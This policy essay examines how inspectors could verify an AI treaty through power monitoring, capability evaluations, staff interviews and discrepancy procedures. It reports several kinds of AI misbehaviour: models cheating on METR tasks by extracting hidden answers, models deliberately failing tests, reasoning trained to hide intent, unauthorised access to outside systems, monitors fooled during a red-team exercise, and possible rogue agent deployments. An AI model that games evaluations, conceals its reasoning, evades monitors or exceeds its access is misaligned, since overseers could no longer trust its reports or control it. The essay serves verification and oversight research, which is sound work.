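These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected a year or two earlier, when they thought it would probably be difficult to classify a determined state's work from power use. The best disguise in the simulations varied the amount of work in each step so much that, in tests on a small model, the operator needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

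Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for five-minute periods would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the rate to roughly one in a thousand per day by combining the evidence from many periods. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 40,000 a day on 16,000 chips, but that rate is based on a single alarm, which is very little evidence.

Network traffic can also identify a job. *NVBleed* (2025) showed that a spy program monitoring one of the links between Nvidia chips could infer which scientific application or AI model another user was running on two, four or eight chips. The models were small and nobody was trying to disguise them, so this is weaker evidence for inspectors than the power experiments.

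#### Questions that the detectors depend on

Kimpson's method depends on the recordings of permitted work. If the inspectors leave out a kind of work that the operator declared, the monitor sounds an alarm almost constantly and they will soon notice. Sabotaged recordings are harder to spot. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected one form of hidden training at all. It still caught more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so a test using only that would not have exposed the problem.

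Inspectors should therefore question the people who were present. They could ask the administrator which jobs were running on the chips during the recording, who else had access, and whether anyone had changed the schedule that day. They should also ask a user whose job was supposed to be running the same questions.

An operator could keep a facility's power meter reading flat by installing batteries that discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate. Such batteries also have a legitimate purpose, because power swings from large training runs can disturb the electricity grid. Inspectors would ask the facility engineer what equipment sits between the meter and the chips, and when and why the company bought it. They could then install a second meter between that equipment and the chips.

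Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, has a similar pattern of activity to training. If the software raises an alarm at two in the morning, the first person to ask is whoever was on shift. The agreement may also allow fine-tuning or small training runs at the same site, and the pattern alone would not distinguish these from forbidden runs.

### Small and scattered clusters

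Power records become much less useful as the hidden project gets smaller. The 16,000 chips in the worked ledger draw about 19 megawatts. A secret job on 500 more would add 0.6 megawatts, or 3 per cent, which is less than the effect of the hot summer. Yet 500 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 91 days, enough to break MIRI's limit. The detection software might not help. In the simulations, it could detect a run that used most of the site's AI power, even when the run's share fell to a fifth, but it treated runs of around 1 per cent as normal background.

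Wasil and colleagues similarly expect that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations. They add that a state could disguise a data centre's consumption by building the centre inside a power plant.

Splitting a project among several sites causes the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a developer spread 16,000 chips over twenty buildings, each building would draw only about a megawatt. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. One remedy they propose is to give the chips within each group of 128 fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but too slow to exchange the updates that training requires. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to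 read any code.

Where no such limit exists, interviewers could usefully ask about the network links between buildings. Chips in twenty buildings cannot train one model efficiently unless they can exchange a lot of data, so someone has to order the connections. The network engineers would know which sites they had connected and when, and the telecommunications company that installed the cables would have its own copy of the contract.

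## Questions about capability results

An AI agreement might let a developer release a model only if tests show that it lacks some dangerous ability. The developer would then want a low score, whereas companies ordinarily compete for high ones. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers gave up early or tested the wrong version, and the employees who ran the test know what happened.

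### What a score leaves out

A developer usually has many versions of a model, including checkpoints from different stages and copies with and without training to refuse dangerous requests. A version that refuses may score close to zero on a test about nerve agents even though its parameters still hold the knowledge. An insider or a thief could then remove the refusals with a little more training. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied both the final version and one it called "railfree".

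Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow a model and what tools to give it. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of server in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but over 50 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. An attacker can usually make 50 attempts. A model that can run code and correct its own mistakes will also do much better than one that has to answer in a single message.

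If a model saw the test questions during training, its score will normally overstate its ability. Under an agreement, the greater worry is that a developer could train the model to fail the questions. Inspectors might notice this if the model scored 12 per cent on the known questions and 45 per cent on new ones of the same difficulty.

Even an excellent test covers only the model the developer submits. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rule requiring tests only before release would not apply to such a model, though the company's researchers could still use it.

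The scoring rule can determine whether a model appears to exceed a limit. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. If an agreement set a limit of 50 hours, the model would be well below or well above it depending on the scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

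Inspectors should ask how the testers scored cheating, and should read some of the transcripts. If a model cheats on a programming test, the run may count as a failure but still be good evidence that the model is skilled at breaking into computers.

### Questions for evaluators, trainers and managers

These examples, like those for training runs, ask what people did and leave out why the developer's methods work.

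| Whom to ask | Question | Records to compare with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Which version did you test, and which safeguards were on? | The hash of the tested file; the settings for the test |
| Evaluator | How many attempts did the model get at each task, and with what tools? | Evaluation transcripts; the computing bill for the test |
| Evaluator | Which runs did you repeat, discard or rescore, and why? | Scheduling logs, set against the published results |
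| Trainer | Did the model train on these test questions, or on tasks like them? | A search of the training data; a repeat test with new questions |
| Trainer | What further training has the model had since the test? | Hashes and dates of later checkpoints |
| Manager | Has any employee used a model that your evaluators have not tested? | Lists of internal models; usage logs |
| Manager | Who decided that the testing was sufficient, and did anyone object? | Minutes; approval messages |

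The question about untested models needs only a yes or no, because it doesn't cover what those models can do. If the answer is yes, the company can supply a hash and a date for the test. Inspectors can also ask ordinary programmers, who use the company's internal models every day and would probably notice a new one.

The hash of the tested file should match a checkpoint that the company registered during training. A match does not show that the transcripts came from that file, so inspectors would also have to rerun some of the tasks. They should not expect identical results, because a model's output is partly random. Suppose the company reports that its model solved 30 of 100 tasks, and the repeat test gives 38. If all the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, and an honest company would see a gap of eight points or more nearly a quarter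 of the time. A repeat score of 50 would require more explanation, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 300 tests.

Effort is the hardest thing to check, because nobody can prove that they did their best. An evaluator who spent a month on a model should be able to describe what she tried, what raised the score and what she would have tried next. If she used one prompt and stopped, the transcripts will all begin the same way. Inspectors could also have their own specialists work on the model for a week at the developer's premises. If the specialists raised the score from 20 to 60 per cent, the inspectors would have good reason to interview the original testers again.

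### Written answers from companies

METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has come closest to questioning developers in this way. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily. It takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts model access and free usage, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

In August 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could cause a catastrophic loss of human control. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But this reasoning is good evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and an outsider can't tell that from a transcript. METR also gave OpenAI a new "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the capability measurements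 and monitoring results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

Readers cannot judge for themselves how much to trust the answers. In an online comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from its GPT-5 report, which included details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. But the exact wording would have been the most useful redacted material for anyone drafting questions for an AI agreement, because an honest person can answer "Did you train on the test?" and "Did you intentionally train on the test?" differently.

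METR ran a broader pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested their most capable internal models, sent a questionnaire, and collected other non-public information, such as how the companies used AI agents and what misbehaviour they had seen. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence and mentions no staff interviews.

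That evidence included statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also had information about the models' architecture, which indicated that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and it tested how the models performed without written reasoning. An inspector would want the same combination, because a company can give false answers about architecture as well as training, but would find it harder to fake the tests too.

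METR also had a researcher work inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour, which was more revealing than asking questions. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The monitoring systems that METR examined had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, so a manager could have used true examples to support a claim that the monitoring worked.

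In June 2026 OpenAI updated its key answers to the pilot questionnaire for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This practice is worth copying because a changed answer gives an interviewer something specific to ask about. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

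### Asking the staff

METR interviewed key employees for its October 2025 review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to commit dangerous sabotage. METR also received internal documents and written answers, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. An interviewer who has both documents and written answers can ask an employee why the two differ, which is impossible with a questionnaire alone.

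Surveying employees worked less well. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It based its assessment of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers had seen the survey questions and details of the follow-up, and they found weaknesses in the sample size, the framing, and how finely the questions distinguished between levels of ability. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, as many as 17 per cent of all staff could disagree, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

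After its Mythos Preview model showed a sudden jump in capability, Anthropic also interviewed the staff involved to confirm that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on the jump, quotes Anthropic as calling this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. International inspectors would have a harder time with this problem, because they would need to be told what an advance was to judge how much AI contributed to it.

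Outside reviewers have since gained more access to staff. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face incident, METR argued that independent investigators should be able to interview employees, read complete transcripts, rerun the models and search the training data. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. According to the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. Reviewers in the building can ask an employee about an odd result the day they find it, before anyone has prepared an answer.

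### What the public version leaves out

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) came from an engagement that began before this arrangement. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

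Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, so readers at least learned that the missing examples mattered. Inspectors who prepared for an interview from a company's summary would likewise start with too favorable a view of its monitoring. They should ask the monitoring staff to describe cases the software missed, rather than to rate how well it worked.

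Anthropic withheld much more from METR's next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR had kept the right to say that important evidence was missing.

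A public report can be less precise than the private version. Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had greatly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 for the speed-up factor. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

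The public statement matched the central estimate, so nobody had to lie. But if an agreement set a limit of 2 and inspectors asked only whether the company was below it, the company could truthfully say yes and the inspectors would not learn that it was unsure. They should ask for the estimate, the range the staff considered plausible and the reasons the estimate might be wrong. They could then ask the same question of someone who had argued for a higher figure.

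### When a sincere answer is wrong

OpenAI tries not to let graders, the scoring software used in reinforcement learning, score a model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to conceal its intentions. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some of its models. After investigating, it concluded that the error was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely supports this conclusion, with an estimate that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

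If an inspector had asked an OpenAI researcher before the discovery whether the company graded its models' reasoning, the researcher would probably have said no in good faith and been wrong about the affected models. If the inspector had asked whether the company did so intentionally, as in the statements METR collected for its pilot, "no" would have been true but would have missed the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, also lists a similar exposure of Anthropic's models' reasoning to grading pressure.

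To find out whether graders saw the model's reasoning, an interviewer can ask, "What text did each grader receive?" and then, "How do you know?" One engineer may reply that company policy forbids showing the reasoning to graders, while another may say that she searched the graders' inputs last week. Only the second engineer has checked what the graders received. If ten people have read the same policy, their ten matching answers are little better evidence than one, so inspectors should ask for the inputs themselves, or for the result of a search they watched someone run.

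Anthropic made an honest mistake about its own test records in July 2026, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, and these revealed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million that software flagged, and found nothing else as serious. If inspectors had interviewed a manager on 1 August, she would have sincerely told them that there were three incidents. She could also have explained which transcripts the search covered, which would have given the inspectors a way to find the error. In this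 case, METR's request for records was more useful than a question about the incidents would have been.

The incidents also show that evaluators can be wrong about their own test conditions. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An evaluator who relied on the test plan to answer the question about tools would have given the wrong answer, and the network log would have shown the mistake.

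Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, affecting 133 million chats. During those eleven months, many employees could have believed the filters covered everyone.

People also misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed that the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge their effect. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated on average that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the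 earlier trial. An inspector who wants to know whether AI has sped up a laboratory should therefore ask when projects began and ended and how many people worked on them, then compare the projects herself.

### Levels of assurance, and inspectors from a rival state

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how voluntary reviews could grow into regular audits. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, including the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and staff interviews. The depth of access would depend on how certain the audit needed to be. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and a finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. Letting findings lapse would suit capability results, since a few more days of training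 can make a test out of date.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors would see more non-public information and depend less on the company's own statements. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is yet technically or organisationally feasible. Interviews at the lower levels can correct misunderstandings and uncover mistakes, but the auditors still have to assume that the company is broadly honest, which would not be a safe assumption in an agreement between rivals.

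METR's reviews also do not test how well interviews detect deliberate lies. A company with a secret can decline a review, so those that agree usually have little to hide, or believe they have little to hide. Their employees might fear losing their jobs if they contradicted a manager, but no security service has told them what to say. Nobody outside the company knows the full truth, so there is no way to calculate how often METR's questions have exposed a deliberate lie. METR reported greater confidence after OpenAI completed the checklist. That judgement may well have been right, but it was not based on a measured detection rate.

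The reviews also rely on a reviewer who can see secrets without becoming a competitor. Anthropic let METR examine the evidence about its research speed, then hid most of the best evidence from other developers. An inspector from a rival state would be working for the kind of reader Anthropic was hiding that evidence from. The company would have to withhold it in the interview too, and the inspector would see roughly what the public saw. Neutral reviewers could see more if both governments trusted them to report only whether a result was above or below the limit.

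Before signing an agreement, states could test how well interviewers detect a false capability result. A company could agree to understate a harmless result, such as a model's score at chess, and tell a few of its evaluators to defend the false figure. Interviewers would then try to identify the false result among several, first from the answers alone and then with the transcripts and a repeat test. Staff who volunteered would be under far less pressure than engineers whose government had ordered them to lie, but the exercise would show how much the transcripts and repeat test added to the interviews.

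## What happens when answers and records disagree

Most disagreements between an interview and a record will have an innocent cause. Inspectors therefore need a procedure that clears honest parties quickly without letting violators explain away the evidence against them.

In an invented case, a facility engineer tells inspectors that her company shut down Hall 3 for maintenance from 4 to 11 June. The inspectors' own power meter shows that the hall drew about 1.9 megawatts for 40 hours that week. If that power ran the hall's 1,600 H100 chips at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could have performed 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is just under the draft treaty's limit for post-training, but nine times the level at which the company would have had to declare the run.

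### From discrepancy to finding

The steps below are illustrative, and run from cheap and private to expensive and public.

| Step | In the Hall 3 case | Innocent answer that could end the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the record | Test the meter's clock and trace the wiring | The meter also supplies Hall 4 |
| Ask the same person again | Go through the week day by day with the engineer's own calendar | The shutdown began two days later than she thought |
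| Ask others, separately | Ask the night technician and the maintenance contractor what they did that week | Both remember testing the chips at full load after the repair |
| Request further records | Obtain work orders, scheduler logs and the contractor's invoice | The invoice lists a 40-hour load test |
| Invite the prover's explanation | Send a written question with a deadline | The company explains the test and offers to repeat it |
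| Request a challenge inspection | Visit the hall, copy the storage logs and question the people named so far | The logs contain test files and no checkpoints |
| Report | Set out the evidence, the explanation and anything still unexplained | |

The recheck should be blind where possible. When the IAEA began taking environmental samples routinely in the 1990s, it kept the samples anonymous during analysis. An analyst who doesn't know that a power reading comes from a suspected site is less likely to be swayed by what her colleagues expect her to find.

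Once the company learns which week the inspectors are interested in, it can prepare its staff and tidy its records. The inspectors should therefore ask for records for all of June, interview the engineer's colleagues on the same day, and copy the logs before sending the written question. It would also help to write down beforehand what evidence an innocent explanation should have left. A load test, for example, needs a work order and somebody who read the results.

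### The nuclear procedure

The Additional Protocol, printed in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), contains a procedure for handling a "question or inconsistency". A state must amplify or clarify its declaration if asked. The IAEA must give the state a chance to resolve an inconsistency before asking to visit the place concerned, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. The IAEA then has 60 days to tell the state what it did, and 30 days from establishing the result to tell it what it found.

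In an AI inspection, the exception for urgent cases would probably apply more often than the rule, because an operator can delete a log in seconds. As a compromise, inspectors could copy the relevant records immediately but keep the copies sealed until the state has replied.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs how states arrived at this text. Japan wanted to allow the new visits only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. Other governments objected that this would defeat the purpose of the reform, since Iraq had carried out undeclared work at places that already held nuclear material. Under the compromise, inspectors may selectively visit places with nuclear material without having found anything wrong, but they need a question or inconsistency before visiting most other places.

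If an AI agreement copied this division, inspectors could visit declared data centres routinely, and a contradictory interview answer could give them legal grounds to visit other sites. The agreement would have to state that an interview can create an inconsistency. Otherwise a state could argue that only its written declarations count.

The protocol also allows less than two hours' notice in exceptional circumstances, when inspectors are already on a site. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, IAEA officials wanted this to cover an inspector who sees something she does not understand and asks for an explanation and access. The IAEA alone decides which circumstances are exceptional. An interviewer who hears a technician mention an unlisted server room would need a similar right to see it that afternoon.

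The IAEA can also leave a question open, but it must address every anomaly, question and inconsistency before it concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For 2007, it drew that conclusion for 47 of the 82 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. It was still evaluating the other 35, though it had found no sign that they had diverted declared material. Its annual report gave the totals without the additional protocol results for individual states. An AI inspectorate could do the same, so that an unfinished evaluation does not look like an accusation.

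### Acting while the answer is unclear

Inspectors may still be unsure after the clarification and access that the protocol provides for. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in order of increasing severity. The mildest is a request for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.

In a focused investigation, the inspectors would apply their ordinary methods more intensively to the suspicious site, for instance by interviewing more of its staff or checking more of its chips. The IAEA does something similar when it re-establishes a plant's whole physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in the delay and expense, which give the prover a reason to avoid careless discrepancies.

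If the matter remained unclear, the inspectors could use methods that the agreement normally rules out. A compliance test that usually gives only a yes or no could release more detail, although a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm. More people could also read the prover's declarations, starting with the prover's own employees. If necessary, the verifier's inspectors could eventually read the code.

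In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Idling the 16,000 chips in the earlier compute ledger would cost about $768,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the price that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100 in another calculation. A pause would stop any violation on those chips but not one in a hidden data centre.

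The last option is to impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. This would deter a state from spreading one large violation across many small, ambiguous incidents. It would also punish some innocent states, and how many depends on how strongly a discrepancy indicates a violation.

### How much one discrepancy proves

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 inspections, 5 per cent of the inspected parties are breaking the rules. A discrepancy like the one in Hall 3 appears in 60 per cent of the violating cases and 20 per cent of the honest ones. The 50 violators produce 30 discrepancies and the 950 honest parties produce 190, for a total of 220. A discrepancy therefore raises the probability of a violation from 5 to about 14 per cent. A partial penalty at this point would fall on an innocent party about six times in seven.

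The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds:

new odds of violation = old odds × (chance of the discrepancy if violating ÷ chance if honest)

The odds start at 1 to 19, and each discrepancy multiplies them by 60 ÷ 20, or 3. After one discrepancy they are 3 to 19. A second, independent discrepancy of the same strength makes them 9 to 19, which is a probability of about 32 per cent. A third would raise it to 59 per cent.

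Two governments can see the same evidence and disagree about what it means. Suppose one initially puts the probability of a violation at 1 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. A discrepancy that is three times as likely if there is a violation would raise those estimates to about 3 and 43 per cent. The governments are unlikely to settle their disagreement, so the agreement should tie each response to something both sides can count. For example, two independent discrepancies that the prover has not explained within 30 days could trigger a focused investigation.

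#### What rechecking achieves

The early steps can do more to separate honest parties from violators than a second discrepancy would. Suppose that rechecking the record, repeating the interview, asking colleagues and obtaining more records together clear 90 per cent of the honest cases but wrongly clear 10 per cent of the violating ones. Of the 220 discrepancies, 46 would remain, and 27 of those (59 per cent) would involve violators.

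The procedure would have wrongly cleared three violators, and another 20 would never have produced a discrepancy. Inspectors should reopen a few cleared cases at random, so that a state cannot assume a plausible explanation has closed the case.

### When several discrepancies are really one

The rise from 14 to 32 per cent depends on the two discrepancies being independent among both honest parties and violators. In each group, a party with one discrepancy must be no more likely than the others to have the second.

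If the meter's clock in Hall 3 is three days slow, that single fault could make its readings contradict the engineer, the technician and the work order, and the inspectors would count three discrepancies. If the second and third always follow from the first, the probability of a violation stays at 14 per cent. In a less extreme case, a second discrepancy might follow the first in 80 per cent of violating cases and 60 per cent of honest ones, which would raise the probability only to 17 per cent. Inspectors should look for one ordinary mistake that could explain all the discrepancies before they add them up.

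Coached answers are not independent evidence. If ten engineers repeat what a company lawyer told them, the inspectors have effectively heard one statement. The company's scheduler log adds little support if the people who prepared the answers could also edit it.

#### Why agreement can mean so little

The same formula works when answers and records agree. The percentages in the table are again invented, and the starting probability of a violation is 5 per cent.

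| What matches the staff's answers | Chance of a match if honest | Chance of a match if violating | Probability of violation after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log that the prover keeps, after coaching its staff to fit it | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| A log that the prover keeps, without much coaching | 80% | 60% | 3.8% |
| A meter that the verifier keeps | 80% | 40% | 2.6% |
| The verifier's meter and, independently, a foreign supplier's invoice | 64% | 16% | 1.3% |

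In the first row, the inspectors learn nothing from the match, because the prover can arrange one whether or not it is complying. A perfect match could even be slightly suspicious, since honest people forget things. If coached staff matched the log 95 per cent of the time and honest staff only 80 per cent, a match would raise the probability of a violation to nearly 6 per cent.

Independent records help verifiers because a false story has to fit something the prover did not write. One example from nuclear verification is the Megatons to Megawatts programme, under which Russia diluted weapons-grade uranium for use as reactor fuel in the United States. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain that American confidence rested on several kinds of evidence together, including chain-of-custody documents, measurements and continuous monitoring of the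 process.

The prover also has to trust the independent record, or it will blame the instrument for any unfavorable reading. In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to verify surplus weapons material without revealing secrets. They never fully resolved how to authenticate the equipment, according to Mayhew and colleagues. Both sides could test a power meter and seal it together before installation. The company in the Hall 3 case could still dispute what the electricity was for, but would find it harder to deny that the hall had used it.

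### Forgetting and refusing

Honest mistakes tend to differ from person to person. If six technicians date the shutdown from memory, some will probably place it too early and others too late. If all six give the same wrong date, they probably relied on the same source, which could be a briefing or just a mistaken entry in the team's calendar.

The parties could agree in advance on how large a mistake has to be before it counts as a discrepancy. For an event three months ago, a date that is wrong by less than a week might not count unless there was another witness or record that gave reason for the same doubt. A loose tolerance also helps violators, so the parties should set a narrower one for things people rarely forget, such as whether they moved to another building.

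A refusal is harder to interpret, because honest companies also have secrets. Suppose that violators refuse to answer a certain question 30 per cent of the time and honest companies 15 per cent. If the probability of a violation was 5 per cent beforehand, a refusal doubles the odds and raises the probability to 9.5 per cent. That would justify further questions, but hardly a penalty.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has committed a substantive violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or it could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second rule seems safer for interviews. Inspectors would not have to prove that a hidden training run existed, and the parties could match the penalty to the refusal. Under the first rule, a rival could ask about trade secrets just to provoke a refusal, which would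 then be presumed to be a substantive violation.

Individual employees should still be free to decline questions, and the rule should apply only after the prover has rejected reasonable alternatives. The Additional Protocol makes a similar distinction for managed access. Rosenthal and colleagues read it as letting the state decide which information is commercially sensitive, while the IAEA decides what it needs to do to resolve the question. A company could therefore keep its training method secret, but could not use that secrecy to stop inspectors from finding out what ran in Hall 3.

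### Who decides

American and Soviet negotiators usually gave this task to a bilateral commission. Such a commission can meet privately, and its members can discuss military secrets that neither side would show to an international organisation. But each side has a veto in practice, and a commission cannot help much if the governments no longer want a solution.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had a commission for compliance disputes, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the commission failed to resolve them. Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the parties for not making full use of the commission. They advise states to raise concerns early and, where possible, confidentially, because governments find it much harder to change their positions once a dispute is public.

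This advice is sensible for a dispute about one hall and 40 hours of electricity, but if a suspected run is still under way, confidential talks could give the violator time to finish it. An agreement could therefore keep the early steps private but set a deadline for each, after which the case automatically moves to the next step.

An international body would be more neutral, but it depends on its members for access and money, and two great powers might not let it judge their most valuable industry. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the United States or China block a challenge inspection of itself, so if either were under suspicion, it could stop the procedure just before the most intrusive step.

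It would be better to separate establishing the facts from deciding how to respond. A neutral technical team could decide whether the meter worked, whether two discrepancies are independent and whether an explanation fits the records. The two governments would then decide in a commission what to do about the finding. To prevent either government from vetoing the challenge inspection, it could go ahead unless both voted to cancel it. Either government might still reject the finding or leave the agreement, but only after the neutral team had reported the evidence.

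### Testing the procedure before anyone relies on it

The 60 and 20 per cent in the calculations are assumptions. States could replace them with measurements by holding mock inspections in which some sites hide a harmless violation and others are honest.

Nuclear verification has a long history of exercises, but most of them did not test what happens when answers and records disagree. In the 1990s the IAEA tested unannounced inspections at fuel plants in the United States and Sweden and at research reactors in Canada and South Africa. It also tested remote monitoring at a store of mixed-oxide fuel in Switzerland and a store of highly enriched uranium in the United States, and judged it effective and competitive in cost. Rosenthal and colleagues report that in field trials of short-notice access, inspectors already at a site reached the place they asked to see within 15 minutes in 34 of 35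 cases. That is a good result for access, but the hosts had volunteered, and the figure does not measure how often inspectors would detect cheating.

To reduce disputes over secrets, states in the same trials marked in advance the places where they might need managed access. IAEA officials said that this had worked easily and helped to avoid surprises. An AI pilot could similarly ask a company to list, before interviews begin, the subjects its staff would not discuss and another way to check each one.

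Later exercises dealt with dismantling nuclear warheads. The United Kingdom and Norway worked on practical procedures from 2007 to 2015, then continued with the United States and Sweden until 2019. Mayhew and colleagues describe a three-day workshop in which 25 diplomats, military experts and officials simulated negotiations on warhead verification. These projects helped people develop procedures and practise negotiating them. Measuring how reliable interviews are would require an exercise in which some participants are assigned to lie and a referee knows the truth.

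AI verification has even less to draw on. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which a friendly team tries to defeat the system. But their table of selected research challenges covers only the technical layers, partly because their work is unclassified, so interviews have no comparable research agenda. Researchers have measured false-alarm rates for detecting training from a chip's power use, but apparently nobody has published a false-alarm rate for interviews with chip operators.

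#### A mock inspection with planted violations

A domestic pilot would be easiest to start with, because a government could inspect companies on its own territory without showing their secrets to a rival. A referee would secretly assign each site to be either violating or honest. At the violating sites, a small team would carry out a forbidden but harmless job, such as an undeclared training run on public data, and would have several weeks to prepare a cover story. The honest sites would include ordinary mistakes, such as a clock set to the wrong time or a forgotten test, because inspectors also need to learn how often they accuse innocent people.

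The inspectors should not know how many sites are cheating. As in the exercise with the false chess score, they would judge first from the interviews alone and then with the records, but a second team would work only from the records. Comparing the two teams' results would show whether the interviews had added anything. The referee could also note which step exposed each violation and which cleared each honest site.

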